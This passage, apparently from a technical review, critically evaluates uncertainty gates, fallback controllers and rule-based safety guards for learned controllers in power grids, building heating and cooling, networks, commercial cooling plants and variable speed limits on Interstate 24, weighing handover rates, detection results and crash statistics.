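The driving studies mostly set their epistemic thresholds just above the normal range of scores. Zhang instead bases the threshold on states in which the policy does badly. On separate data, he calculates how much more constraint cost the policy incurs, and how much less reward it earns, than a reference policy from each of many starting states. A state counts as critical if the shortfall is more than three times an accepted tolerance. The threshold is a low quantile of the scores in these critical states. With 200 critical states and a miss tolerance of 10%, it lies just above the 20 lowest scores, and the gate catches the other 180.

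This rule limits missed hazards but not unnecessary handovers. If more than a tenth of the critical states have scores as low as ordinary ones, a 10% miss tolerance pushes the threshold into the range of ordinary scores, and the gate hands over on many ordinary days.

The tolerance also applies only to hazards that resemble the calibration data. Zhang used artificial surges in demand, losses of solar power, price spikes and steep evening rises in load. Corroded cables, which he mentions as a source of slow change, could cause a different pattern of failures, and the gate's miss rate might then be far from 10%.

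### What the handovers achieved

The optimiser that takes over looks for the cheapest settings for the current hour that keep the network within its limits, using simplified power-flow equations that make the problem easier to solve. Zhang measured how much of the policy's extra constraint cost in critical states this fallback controller removed. The last column is a rough calculation of what random handover would achieve at the same rate:

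| Miss tolerance | Episodes handed over | Extra constraint cost removed | Random handover (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% | 61.5% |

Zhang did not test random handover. The calculation assumes that the fallback controller runs each episode it receives in full and removes all the extra cost there. On these assumptions, the score selects episodes well, because at the 20% tolerance the gate leaves 12% of the extra cost, while random handover would leave 38.5%.

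Most of the reduction would still come from giving the optimiser so many episodes. Lowering the tolerance from 20% to 10% handed over another 14.3% of the episodes but removed only another 6% of the extra cost, while a random selection of the same size would remove about 14%. The gate may have already selected the worst episodes, which would explain why the last handovers achieved little.

Zhang built the test episodes to be unusual, so these handover rates do not describe normal operation. His detection tests give some idea of the rate on ordinary days. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar episodes, the ensembles also flagged between 5.8% and 7.8% of familiar ones. If one day in 50 is unusual, and the gate hands over 75.8% of unusual days and 6% of ordinary ones, the fallback controller would run the network on about 7.4% of all days, about four fifths of them ordinary.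 The real figures could be quite different, because the detection tests used a different threshold.

### Detecting unfamiliar days and ranking their cost

Zhang also compared the ensemble with four standard detectors that do not use rewards. These measure how unusual the features from the policy's network are compared with those from familiar episodes, for example by estimating the density of familiar examples around them. The best of the four had an AUROC of 0.977. The ensembles scored between 0.971 and 0.986, depending on their size, and the seven-member ensemble did worse than the best standard detector. An operator who only wanted to know whether a day was unfamiliar would gain little from training an ensemble.

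The ensemble was much better at indicating how badly the policy would do. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the lost reward, where 1 would mean that both ranked the episodes identically. The simple detectors had slightly negative correlations, between −0.16 and −0.22. For extra constraint cost, the ensemble's correlation was 0.46, and the others were at most 0.11. This is good evidence for the ensemble, because a gate with a limited number of handovers should use them where the policy does the most damage.

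The scale of the costs may explain part of this result, because the score is in units of squared return and tends to be higher when costs are large. If each member's error is a fixed percentage of the expected cost, a day with ten times the cost will have a hundred times the score, even though the members' relative disagreement is the same. Comparing the score with a ranking by predicted cost alone would show how much the disagreement adds.

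### False measurements

Zhang simulated attacks with false sensor readings in his other test case, a 20-kilovolt network with two substations. The attacker can change readings of voltages, line loads, equipment and power exchange with the wider grid, each by a limited amount. In one version, the attacker knows the ensemble's weights and uses them to find changes that reduce the predicted return or raise the predicted cost. In the other, the attacker can only try changes and see how the system's estimates respond.

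When the attacker had full knowledge, the epistemic score generally rose throughout the day as the attacker took more steps. Attacks without that knowledge raised the score at several hours, in a different pattern. Zhang reports the changes in the score but not how many attacks would have triggered a handover.

Neither attack tried to keep the ensemble members in agreement. A harder test would be an attacker who knew about the gate and searched for readings that mislead the policy while keeping the score low. Handing over to the optimiser may not help much, because if it receives the same false voltages, it will choose settings for the wrong network state. It would need independent measurements, or a check that the readings are consistent with one another.

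### What the policy adds to the optimiser

The optimiser needs an up-to-date model of the network and has to be ready every hour in case the gate hands control to it. An operator who maintains the optimiser and its model could let the optimiser run the network permanently. Zhang's main argument for the policy is speed, but in his tests the controller makes one decision an hour. Speed matters only if the optimiser cannot finish in the time available, and Zhang gives no solving times. The argument would be stronger for decisions every few seconds, or for a network too large to optimise within the hour.

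A better reason to use the policy is that it can plan ahead. The fallback optimiser minimises only the current hour's cost, so it will not pay to charge a battery at noon to avoid expensive power at seven in the evening. A policy that maximises long-term reward can learn to do this. A long handover to the optimiser could therefore leave the batteries empty before the evening peak, even if every hourly decision is the cheapest available.

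As a reference, Zhang also used an offline optimiser that planned several hours ahead. It kept the network within all its limits, with an average reward of −16.53. With one choice of penalty weights, the policy scored −17.58, equivalent to about 6% higher costs, and committed small violations of the limits. The comparison may favour the planner if it was given the day's demand and sunshine in advance, which an operator would not have. But on these figures, the policy is worth using only where planning ahead in real time is too slow or the forecasts are too poor.

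### A guard that simulates the next step

Engineers who have a model of the network can also use it to check the policy's actions before they take effect. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests such a safety guard. The policy can disconnect one power line or do nothing. The guard simulates the grid one step ahead and replaces the chosen action with doing nothing if it would load any line beyond 98% of its limit.

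Malik trained ordinary policies and "hierarchical" ones, in which a high-level policy sets goals for the layout of the grid and a lower layer carries them out. All the training took place on a small grid. He then tested the policies on the same grid after a forced line failure, and on a larger grid that was absent from training. An episode lasted at most 200 steps:

| Test | Arrangement | Steps survived | Peak line load (% of limit) | Actions blocked per episode |
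|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line failure | Ordinary policy | 50 | 121 | 0 |
| Line failure | Ordinary policy with guard | 158 | 114 | 23.6 |
| Line failure | Hierarchical policy with guard | 200 | 85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Ordinary policy | 200 | 88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Guard without hierarchy | 200 | 91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy, no guard | 200 | 98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy with guard | 200 | 87 | 12.4 |

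Malik claims that the guard enforces the limits regardless of how good the policy is or what it was trained on. The second row contradicts this, since the average peak load was 114% of the limit with the guard in place. This is probably because doing nothing is not always safe. After a line fails, the remaining lines may already carry too much power, and blocking further disconnections does not relieve them. The guard did help the ordinary policy survive three times as long.

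The guard contributed little to the best result after a line failure, because it blocked only one action in every four episodes. Most of the improvement presumably came from the hierarchical policy, but Malik did not test that policy without the guard under the same conditions. On the larger grid, every arrangement kept the grid running to the end, and the ordinary policy had almost the same peak load as the full system, so that test gives little support to his claim that ordinary policies are too fragile. The paper still contains an instruction to insert two missing charts, so its results need confirmation.

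Malik's guard and Zhang's gate depend on different assumptions. The guard needs a simulator that predicts the next state correctly, accurate measurements of the whole grid, and a safe replacement action. It had the first two in Malik's tests because the test environment supplied its own model and complete state. The guard can handle unusual demand as long as the model still describes the grid. Zhang's gate needs ensemble members that disagree when the policy does badly, examples of bad decisions for setting the threshold, and an optimiser that does better than the policy.

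Zhang's optimiser already requires a model of the network, so his system could also include a guard that uses the model to check each proposed action. Calculating the power flows for one action is usually much easier than searching for the best action, and it would directly reveal an immediate overload. This one-step check would not reveal that the policy was draining the batteries too early, but the ensemble might, because it predicts long-term returns. The fairest test of the gate would be to add it to a system that already has such a guard and count how many further failures it prevents.

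### Heating and cooling

Buildings change temperature slowly, so a single bad decision rarely does much harm and a controller has time to calculate. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024; earlier version 2023) describes CLUE, which controls heating and cooling in a simulated office building with five zones. CLUE predicts temperatures with a Gaussian process instead of an ensemble. A Gaussian process bases its predictions on recorded situations similar to the present one, and its uncertainty grows as they become less similar.

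Ding and colleagues first examined an ensemble of neural networks that predicted the building's temperature. Even after the ensemble was trained on nearly four years of data, 2.1% of its predictions were wrong by more than 2 °C. More data did not solve the problem because the ordinary controller keeps a building within a narrow range of temperatures, so even years of records contain few examples outside it. The large errors also came in runs, and 68% to 89% of them immediately followed another. A controller that relies on such predictions could therefore leave a room uncomfortable for hours, even though their average error is small.

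Every 15 minutes, CLUE makes a decision in four steps:

1. It generates 1,000 possible sequences of thermostat settings for the next five hours and predicts the results.
2. It discards every sequence whose first predicted temperature is too uncertain.
3. It ranks the remaining sequences by comfort and energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty later in the sequence.
4. It carries out the first setting of the best sequence. If no sequence remains, the building's ordinary rule-based controller acts.

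The building's engineers can set the threshold by specifying the largest acceptable prediction error in degrees, such as 1 °C. A program then searches past data for the uncertainty level that best separates larger errors from smaller ones. A limit of 1 °C gave an uncertainty threshold of 0.8 in Pittsburgh and 1.4 in Tucson. With this method, engineers don't have to choose an arbitrary number that they can't interpret. However, Ding and colleagues used only seven days of data, which contain few large errors, and the thresholds may not hold in another season.

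In tests on the following month, the Gaussian process flagged 87% of the errors above 1 °C, averaged over three cities in January and July, compared with 67% for a five-member ensemble. In Pittsburgh in July, the ensemble flagged only 16%. However, only 28% of the Gaussian process's warnings were correct on average, compared with 51% of the ensemble's. In Tucson in July, fewer than 4% of the Gaussian process's warnings were correct. Its warnings were less often correct partly because it was more accurate overall, which left fewer large errors to detect.

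CLUE reduced comfort violations by an average of 12.07% compared with an existing controller that used an ensemble without a gate. CLUE needed seven days of data from the building, while the other controller needed more than three years, but CLUE also used data from other buildings to choose its initial settings. In all three cities, it had fewer violations than its fallback, a rule-based controller, had when used alone.

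The gate slightly increased energy use. Tightening the threshold in Pittsburgh from 1.1 to 0.3 cut the violation rate by about a seventh and raised consumption by less than 1%, from about 1,124 to 1,134 kWh. Ding and colleagues tuned the error limit in the same simulated building they later used for the comparison, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere.

On one January day, the gate handed 26 of the 85 decisions (about 30%) to the rule-based controller. In the late afternoon, an ungated version of CLUE turned the heating off too early because it expected the room to cool more slowly than it did. The temperature fell into a range with little data, where the controller underestimated how much heat the room needed, and this led to 135 minutes of discomfort. The gated version handed over two decisions during those hours and avoided all of the discomfort. These two handovers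 also made later predictions more reliable by keeping the room in the range with more data.

The other 24 handovers had no such visible benefit that day. Ding and colleagues did not compare the gate with random handover, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing those two decisions correctly. They also tested CLUE only in simulation, whereas other learned controllers have run live cooling plants.

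### Video streaming and data centres

Communications networks are one of the clearest cases for a gate, because a learned policy may do best in familiar conditions and a simple rule in unfamiliar ones. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems*, studied this problem in video streaming. A video player has to choose the picture quality of the next few seconds before the connection speed is known. If the quality is too high for the connection, the video stalls.

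A learned policy for choosing video quality outperformed other methods when the network resembled its training conditions. It did worse on other networks than simple heuristics, which might, for example, choose the quality according to how much video the player has already stored. Rotman and colleagues therefore monitored the policy in real time and switched to a heuristic when the policy's decisions became uncertain. They tried three signals of uncertainty. Their preliminary results suggest that switching is key to keeping the policy's advantage while avoiding its failures.

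This result is the opposite of the one in the 2026 traffic-signal study by Kwesiga and colleagues, in which a policy with varied training still outperformed actuated control on unfamiliar demand. The heuristic needs no detailed model and almost no computing time, so it avoids the main objection to Zhang's fallback controller. However, stalled videos do much less harm than blackouts, so trial and error is a reasonable way to set the threshold for video but not for a power network.

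More recent work applies the same idea to the computers that provide online services. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, tested a framework that replaces uncertain predictions with a safe fallback. They applied it to deciding how many servers to provide, managing a cluster of computers, and deciding which storage requests to admit. They found that no single uncertainty estimator was best for all three tasks, and that the choice depended on the task's design and the computing resources available.

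The best way to run the fallback depends on how quickly the system must respond. A lightweight fallback can run in parallel with the learned model, so that its answer is ready if the gate rejects the prediction. A more demanding one may have to wait until after the rejection, which saves computing but adds a delay. Zhang's optimiser runs only after a rejection. For a grid decision due within seconds, the time spent calculating the score and then solving the optimisation problem would count towards the deadline.

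### Drift in mobile networks

Mobile operators face sudden faults as well as changes that may last for months, such as new kinds of traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in radio networks, notes that researchers usually evaluate policies by reward and learning speed. In real use, operators must also consider unfamiliar conditions, manipulated measurements, and whether they can inspect and trust the system's decisions.

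Ameur, Brik and Ksentini (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware zero-touch drift management for trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G networks*, proposed a monitor for lasting changes of this kind. In their simulation, a policy divides radio capacity among three services: fast mobile data, connections that need very short delays, and large numbers of simple devices. The monitor combines three measurements into one index:

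D = ⅓ · D_performance + ⅓ · D_behaviour + ⅓ · I · D_uncertainty

The first term measures how far network performance, such as data rates and delays, has moved from its reference values. The second compares the current mix of situations and actions with the mix late in training. The third measures the change in the policy's uncertainty, which a single network estimates by evidential learning. The factor I is 1 at regular intervals and whenever either of the first two terms exceeds its threshold, and is otherwise 0. Between those intervals, a change in uncertainty therefore cannot contribute to a warning until one of the first two terms exceeds its threshold.

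If the index is too high, a rule-based fallback controller takes over while the system retrains the policy on recent data. Ameur and colleagues tested only the detection, so their results do not show whether the fallback controller kept the services running or whether retraining restored the policy. Their index correctly classified 90.6% of cases, compared with 69.8% to 81.2% for three existing methods. The main demonstration used a sudden, persistent change in conditions, which is easier to detect than a gradual one.

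It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. Ameur and colleagues plotted the three terms separately and found that each correlated with the combined index, but any term in a sum is likely to correlate with the total. They did not report the accuracy of an index without the uncertainty term.

For continuous quantities, such as the capacity given to each service, Ameur and colleagues calculate epistemic uncertainty as β / (α − 1), where α and β are outputs of the neural network. They correctly describe this as the expected variance, but expected variance is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the mean is β / (ν(α − 1)), where ν is another output that acts like the number of observations behind the estimate. Without ν, the score can rise because traffic has become more random, even if the policy was trained on plenty of such traffic.

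The monitor could also miss gradual change, because the system updates its reference values with current data whenever the index stays below its threshold. If conditions change a little each week, the reference values change too, and the index may never rise enough to trigger a handover. A fixed reference from the original training data would reveal the accumulated change, but it would also produce more alarms as ordinary traffic grew.

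## Controllers that have run on real infrastructure

Two learned controllers with published designs have run real infrastructure for months. One ran the cooling plants of two commercial sites and used disagreement within an ensemble to reject risky actions. The other sets speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and relies on fixed rules without estimating uncertainty.

### A cooling controller with an ensemble

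*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane tested at two cooling plants. One plant cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other is in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In such plants, chillers cool the water that circulates through the building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The ordinary controller follows rules that engineers wrote for when to run each machine and what temperatures and flows to aim for.

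Every five minutes, BCOOLER uses 50 sensor readings to recommend targets for 12 quantities, such as the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps in use. Its reward is the negative of the plant's energy use. The building's software checks each recommendation and can change it before it reaches the equipment.

The plant's managers and engineers gave BCOOLER two sets of limits. The 59 limits in the first set apply to its actions, so BCOOLER can satisfy them with certainty. The 24 in the second set apply to later sensor readings, such as a maximum temperature for the water supplied to the building. Those readings also depend on the weather and on demand, so BCOOLER has to predict them.

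For these predictions it uses an ensemble of ten networks, which differ in their initial weights and the order in which they receive the training data. Each network predicts energy use and the 24 limited quantities over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER then makes each decision in four steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 actions that satisfy the limits on actions.
2. It discards every action for which the ensemble's mean prediction, plus a margin of one standard deviation, breaks a limit.
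3. It usually chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement.
4. If no action remains, it returns control to the plant's ordinary controller.

This is the action filter described earlier, but with a margin of one standard deviation instead of two. If errors are normally distributed, an action that barely passes has about a 16% chance of breaking the limit, compared with about 2% under the wider margin. The narrower margin may be acceptable in a cooling plant, where the managers tolerated small violations, but it would be harder to justify for an overloaded power line.

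BCOOLER explores in 5% of its decisions. In these, it favours actions for which the ensemble members' predictions of energy use differ, because trying them produces useful data. The filter on predicted violations, which uses the same ensemble, still applies during exploration to reduce the risk of exceeding the limits.

Control also returned to the ordinary controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, and staff on either side could switch BCOOLER off at any time. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to switch it on again by hand, which prevented rapid alternation between the controllers. Luo and colleagues do not say how often any of these handovers happened.

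### A mistake the ensemble could share

Early versions of BCOOLER's model ignored the proposed actions. The ordinary controller follows fixed rules, so many settings never changed in the historical data. A network could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand without learning what the settings do. The problem therefore didn't show up in the prediction error, and it might not have shown up in ensemble disagreement either, because every member was trained on the same data.

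Luo and colleagues detected the mistake by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the one engineers expected. For example, running two chillers when one would be enough should increase energy use. They compiled a few dozen such relationships and used the average error across them as the main criterion for deploying a new model. To correct the mistake, they chose the inputs for each prediction by hand. They also trained the model only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the ordinary controller had produced about ten times as much.

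The ensemble also did not help decide how many chillers to run. A chiller may not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so this decision requires predicting whether the remaining chillers can meet demand for that long. The ensemble predicts only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore used a hand-written rule for this decision, and the uncertainty margin covered only the settings chosen afterwards.

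Sensor errors posed a less obvious risk. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which had a limit of 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which delivered water at exactly 45 °F and saved energy. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would deliver water at 47 °F, above the limit. The ensemble members had all learned the old difference, so they might all still predict that the setting was safe. Luo and colleagues report sudden jumps in readings after recalibration, but no failure of this kind. Such an error would probably not have lasted long, because BCOOLER retrained every day and a large violation would have returned control to the ordinary controller.

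### What alternating days showed

BCOOLER and the ordinary controller ran each plant on alternate days for about three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not be counted as the other's. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time it covered.

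BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the ordinary controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Alternating the controllers daily suits this comparison because a hot week affects both, and over two weeks each runs on every day of the week. Engineers had also improved the ordinary controller's settings before the trial, which made savings harder to achieve.

The savings may not apply to a whole year, because the trials took place mainly in the months between the hot and cold seasons. BCOOLER did better in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment has spare capacity and the controller has more choices. The savings also grew during the trials, possibly because of more data, software fixes or cooler weather, so the percentages come from a system that was still changing.

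BCOOLER stayed within the 24 limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. That record depends partly on continual manual correction of the limits. Some were so tight that both controllers broke them, and Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to fix them. Others contradicted one another, which left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The team also relaxed some limits after noticing that the ordinary controller took useful actions that BCOOLER could not.

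These corrections also affect how to interpret a handover. The filter may reject every action because the situation is unfamiliar and the ensemble disagrees widely, or because two limits cannot both be met. Handovers would have to be counted separately by cause before the counts could show that the uncertainty estimate worked.

The trial did not isolate the ensemble's contribution. Luo and colleagues report no tests with individual components removed, because changes in the weather, equipment and sensors would have made a short comparison unreliable. The energy savings show that the whole system used less energy than the ordinary controller, but not that the uncertainty margin prevented any violations.

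The trial could have measured the margin's effect by rotating among the ordinary controller, BCOOLER with the margin, and BCOOLER without it. The main result would be the number and size of violations instead of the energy saved. Each version would run on a third of the days, so the trial would need to last longer. A cooling plant is a reasonable place for such a test because a brief violation usually does little harm and staff can intervene.

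### Google's data centres and other deployments

BCOOLER grew out of a system for cooling Google's data centres, which Gamble and Gao described in 2018. Luo and colleagues say that the two have a similar core algorithm. If the similarity extends to the filter, ensemble uncertainty also helped protect the data centres. A data centre's cooling demand is steadier than a commercial building's, and the earlier system had fewer actions and limits, so its outcomes were easier to predict.

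Sources disagree about whether the data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts BCOOLER as an example but would count the data-centre system only if a public primary source showed that it used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Predictive control uses a model to forecast the results of possible actions and picks the action with the best forecast. BCOOLER does this too, but Luo and colleagues argue that it also learns by trial and error, because each day's operation produces data that improve the next day's policy. The distinction matters less for uncertainty gates than for claims about reinforcement learning's success, because the same filter could protect either kind of controller.

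Luo and colleagues also list three smaller trials of learned control in buildings: one office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. At that scale, a failure affects few people and a person can easily take over from the controller.

Rawat found that companies usually give a learned policy a narrow task inside a system they already trust. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, an existing method matches drivers to orders every two seconds, and reinforcement learning only estimates the long-term values that the method uses as weights. A poor estimate can lead to a bad match, but the matching method still enforces the company's operating rules. Rawat's table of confirmed deployments contains no traffic signals or grid control rooms, but it also omits the deployment on Interstate 24, so controllers missing from the table may still have been deployed.

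### Speed limits on Interstate 24

Interstate 24 has been the site of two large trials of learned control. The first ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to the timeline published by I-24 MOTION, a camera network on the highway. Researchers drove 100 vehicles with learned controllers there to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest field test of its kind, but its short account does not describe the test's safeguards or any use of uncertainty. Five days of driving would in any case be too short to show how a safeguard handles rare events.

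The second trial involves electronic speed-limit signs on gantries above the road. A rule-based algorithm ran the signs from 20 June 2023 until a learned policy took over on 8 March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed* that the policy controls 67 gantries along 17 miles of highway and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months, affecting 28 million trips. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, an update on the Vanderbilt University project, gives one-year totals of 70 million decisions and 55 million trips.

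All the gantries use the same policy. Every 30 seconds, each one receives the speed of traffic at two nearby radar sensors, the share of time that vehicles occupy those sensors' detection zones, and the limit chosen for the next gantry down the road. The policy selects a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. The reward penalises high limits in congestion, encourages a gradual reduction in the limit before a queue, and favours high limits when traffic is moving freely.

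Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight gantries, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then tested it in a simulation of the full westbound route with 34 gantries. Before the policy controlled any signs, they also ran it on live traffic data without using its outputs. Such a test can safely reveal strange decisions, but not how drivers will respond to them.

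### The mask and the safety guards

The system first applies an action mask, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. US standards allow a reduction of at most 10 miles per hour between successive signs that warn of slowing traffic. The software therefore works backwards from the far end of the road. If the next sign will show 30, the policy may choose only 30 or 40, so a driver approaching a queue might see 60, 50, 40 and then 30.

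Three safety guards can then change the policy's choice:

- **Speed matching** keeps the signs close to the actual speed of traffic, so that drivers can understand them. If the policy chooses 30, the guard replaces it with the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, but never more than 10 above the next sign. With traffic at 43 miles per hour and the next sign at 30, the sign shows 40. The guard also corrects a choice of 70 when the sensors show dense traffic.
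- **The maximum-limit guard** lowers any choice that exceeds the legal limit on that stretch, which is 55 or 65 miles per hour in some places and may be lower during roadworks.
- **The bounce guard** prevents a single sign from showing a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. It lowers 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50. In the 2024 account it used the lower of the two neighbouring limits instead, which would give 30, 30, 50.

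The traffic centre's own software checks the limits again before it displays them. All these checks are fixed rules based on the law, the neighbouring signs and the measured traffic. None estimates whether current traffic resembles the traffic the policy was trained on, so the system has safety guards but no uncertainty gate.

Speed matching uses the same radar data as the policy, so it will not correct a choice of 70 if a sensor wrongly reports fast, sparse traffic during a jam. It can also weaken a good decision. If the policy posts 30 early because it expects a queue, but local traffic is still fast, speed matching may raise the sign to 40.

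The often-quoted figure of 98% is the share of decisions that reached the signs without a guard changing them, but it leaves out the gantries with a lower legal limit:

| Source of the posted limit | Westbound, all gantries | Westbound, 70 mph gantries | Eastbound peak hour, 70 mph gantries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, after the mask | 81.3% | 98.4% | 86.5% |
| Speed matching | 1.8% | 1.3% | 11.7% |
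| Maximum-limit guard | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Bounce guard | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Most interventions by the maximum-limit guard were routine. The policy had learned to set a limit of 70 in free-flowing traffic, and the guard lowered this wherever the law required. The peak-hour figures are more informative, because choosing a limit on an empty road is easy. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed more than one decision in eight. The percentages exclude choices that the mask had already ruled out.

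A low intervention rate is also weak evidence that the policy's decisions were good. It shows that the policy seldom broke the guards' rules, and a harmful limit that broke none of them would count as a success. Zhang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless cited the rate as evidence that the policy was robust. They also compared simulated and real observations, and found that real traffic differed more from the simulation than one real day did from another. This comparison is a useful measure of distribution shift, but they made it after deployment and did not use it to decide when the policy should hand over control.

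### Comparing the policy with the earlier algorithm

Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the learned policy with the latest version of the rule-based algorithm on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Both received the same radar data, but only the policy controlled the signs. They judged the warnings using I-24 MOTION, whose 276 cameras track individual vehicles along about four miles of the highway. From the camera data, they calculated the speeds that drivers would have experienced between gantries. If a driver slowed below 30 miles per hour after passing a sign, that sign should have shown 30.

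The policy gave the correct warning in 88.6% of these cases and the older, rule-based algorithm in 74.4%. The reported 14% improvement is a difference in percentage points. The policy missed 11.4% of the necessary warnings, less than half the 25.6% missed by the rule-based algorithm. About 1.6% of the policy's warnings were false, compared with 1.7% for the rule-based algorithm.

This is better evidence for the policy than the intervention rate, because it measures something drivers need. One weakness is that the rule-based algorithm had no influence on the traffic. If its speed limits had been displayed, they might have changed how drivers behaved, and therefore which warnings were necessary. The size of this effect depends on how many drivers obey the signs.

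The choice of sensor mattered almost as much as the choice of algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues judged the policy by the same radar data it used for control, its success rate was 98.0%. Cameras showed slowdowns that averaging had hidden in the radar data, and the true rate was 88.6%. Giving the policy camera data instead would have raised the true rate to 94.0%, so nearly half of the missed warnings were due to coarse input. An ensemble that received the same radar data might not have flagged these cases, because averaged readings can look like ordinary traffic.

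The second comparison covered 546 unusual slowdowns, caused by crashes and other incidents, between January and June 2024. The policy responded in less than a minute on average, and the rule-based algorithm took 2.15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report this difference as 75%. For incidents that the traffic centre recorded, the centre reported them more than nine minutes after the slowdown began. Some staff started checking the cameras for a crash when the signs changed unexpectedly. The researchers identified the slowdowns by hand from radar data, so the comparison leaves out incidents that the radar did not reveal. During the first part of the period, the policy ran without control of the signs.

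Neither comparison includes a more advanced conventional algorithm. The older algorithm on Interstate 24 mainly bases the displayed speed limit on the current traffic speed, so it tends to react after traffic has slowed. Other conventional algorithms predict how congestion spreads. One of these, SPECIALIST, ran on 14 kilometres of the A12 motorway in the Netherlands and resolved nearly 80% of the stop-and-go waves for which it was activated. A comparison with such a system would better show how much learning adds.

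### Why the crash figures do not settle the matter

The summary of the 2025 paper says that the speed-limit system reduced crashes by 26% and secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier crash, by 50%. The detailed results compare the year before the signs began operating with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When signs showed, or would have shown, a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
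| When signs showed the maximum limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% figure does not appear in these results. It may be the gap between the first two changes, a 14% fall and a 12% rise, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain it. The combined total for the first two rows barely changed, from 42.0 crashes per month to 42.3. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by 5% to 6%.

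Zhang and colleagues suggest that crashes would have increased without the signs, as they did when the signs showed the maximum limit. This is plausible, but it assumes that crashes in free-flowing and congested traffic would otherwise have changed in the same way. The signs could also have changed which hours counted as reduced-limit hours. For the earlier year, the researchers had to calculate when the signs would have shown a reduced limit. If the real signs made traffic smoother, some hours that would have been in the reduced-limit group were instead counted in the maximum-limit group, along with their crashes.

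The 14% reduction, from about 221 crashes in the first year to 190 in the second, could also be due to chance. If crashes occurred independently at a constant rate, the difference between two such years would have a standard deviation of about 20, so a fall of 31 is not very unusual. The drop in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is much too large to be likely by chance alone.

Even if the reduction was real, it could not be credited to the learned policy, because the rule-based algorithm controlled the signs for 262 of the 366 days in the second year. A presentation by the State of Tennessee (2023) shows that crashes between 20 June and 20 August fell by 25%, from 272 in 2022 to 204 in 2023, more than six months before the learned policy took over.

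Other improvements to the corridor between 2018 and 2025 included upgraded traffic signals, emergency pull-offs, longer ramps, message signs and lane-control signs (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The lane-control signs, which can close a lane after a crash, went live on the same day as the speed limits and may have prevented secondary crashes by themselves.

The crash figures also cannot be credited to the safety guards, because the guards applied throughout the policy's operation and nobody compared the same policy with and without them. Some of the guards enforce legal requirements, so a test without them on an open road would be unacceptable. The logs do record how the guards changed the posted limits.

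Later estimates differ. *Tennessee DOT Smart Corridor Sees Decline in Crashes*, published in the trade magazine Roads & Bridges in June 2024, reported the state's figure of 8.5% fewer crashes with deaths or injuries on a 28-mile stretch. The most recent estimate, a 14% reduction based on 1.5 years of data, comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's July 2026 summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits*. Its title says that the system "led to" the reduction, but the evaluation is again a before-and-after comparison. More data reduce the role of chance, but they do not separate the policy's effect from that of the signs or the other improvements.

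Variable speed limits appear to reduce crashes even without a learned policy. Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes and was published before any learned system had controlled speed limits on a real highway. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System* (2026) reports that rates of fatal and injury crashes fell by 22% on part of Interstate 95 in Virginia. The reductions on Interstate 24 could therefore be due to the signs rather than the algorithm that controls them.

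### Choosing a better comparison

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when it includes what happened elsewhere over the same period. Rawat describes a trial of learned pricing at five hotels in Shanghai, where the researchers compared each hotel with a weighted combination of 271 others. A similar study of Interstate 24 could combine several highways with matching earlier crash trends, then check whether Interstate 24's trend diverged from theirs after the signs went live and again after the learned policy took over. This would account for changes that affected all the highways, such as bad weather or growing traffic, but not for new ramps on Interstate 24 alone.

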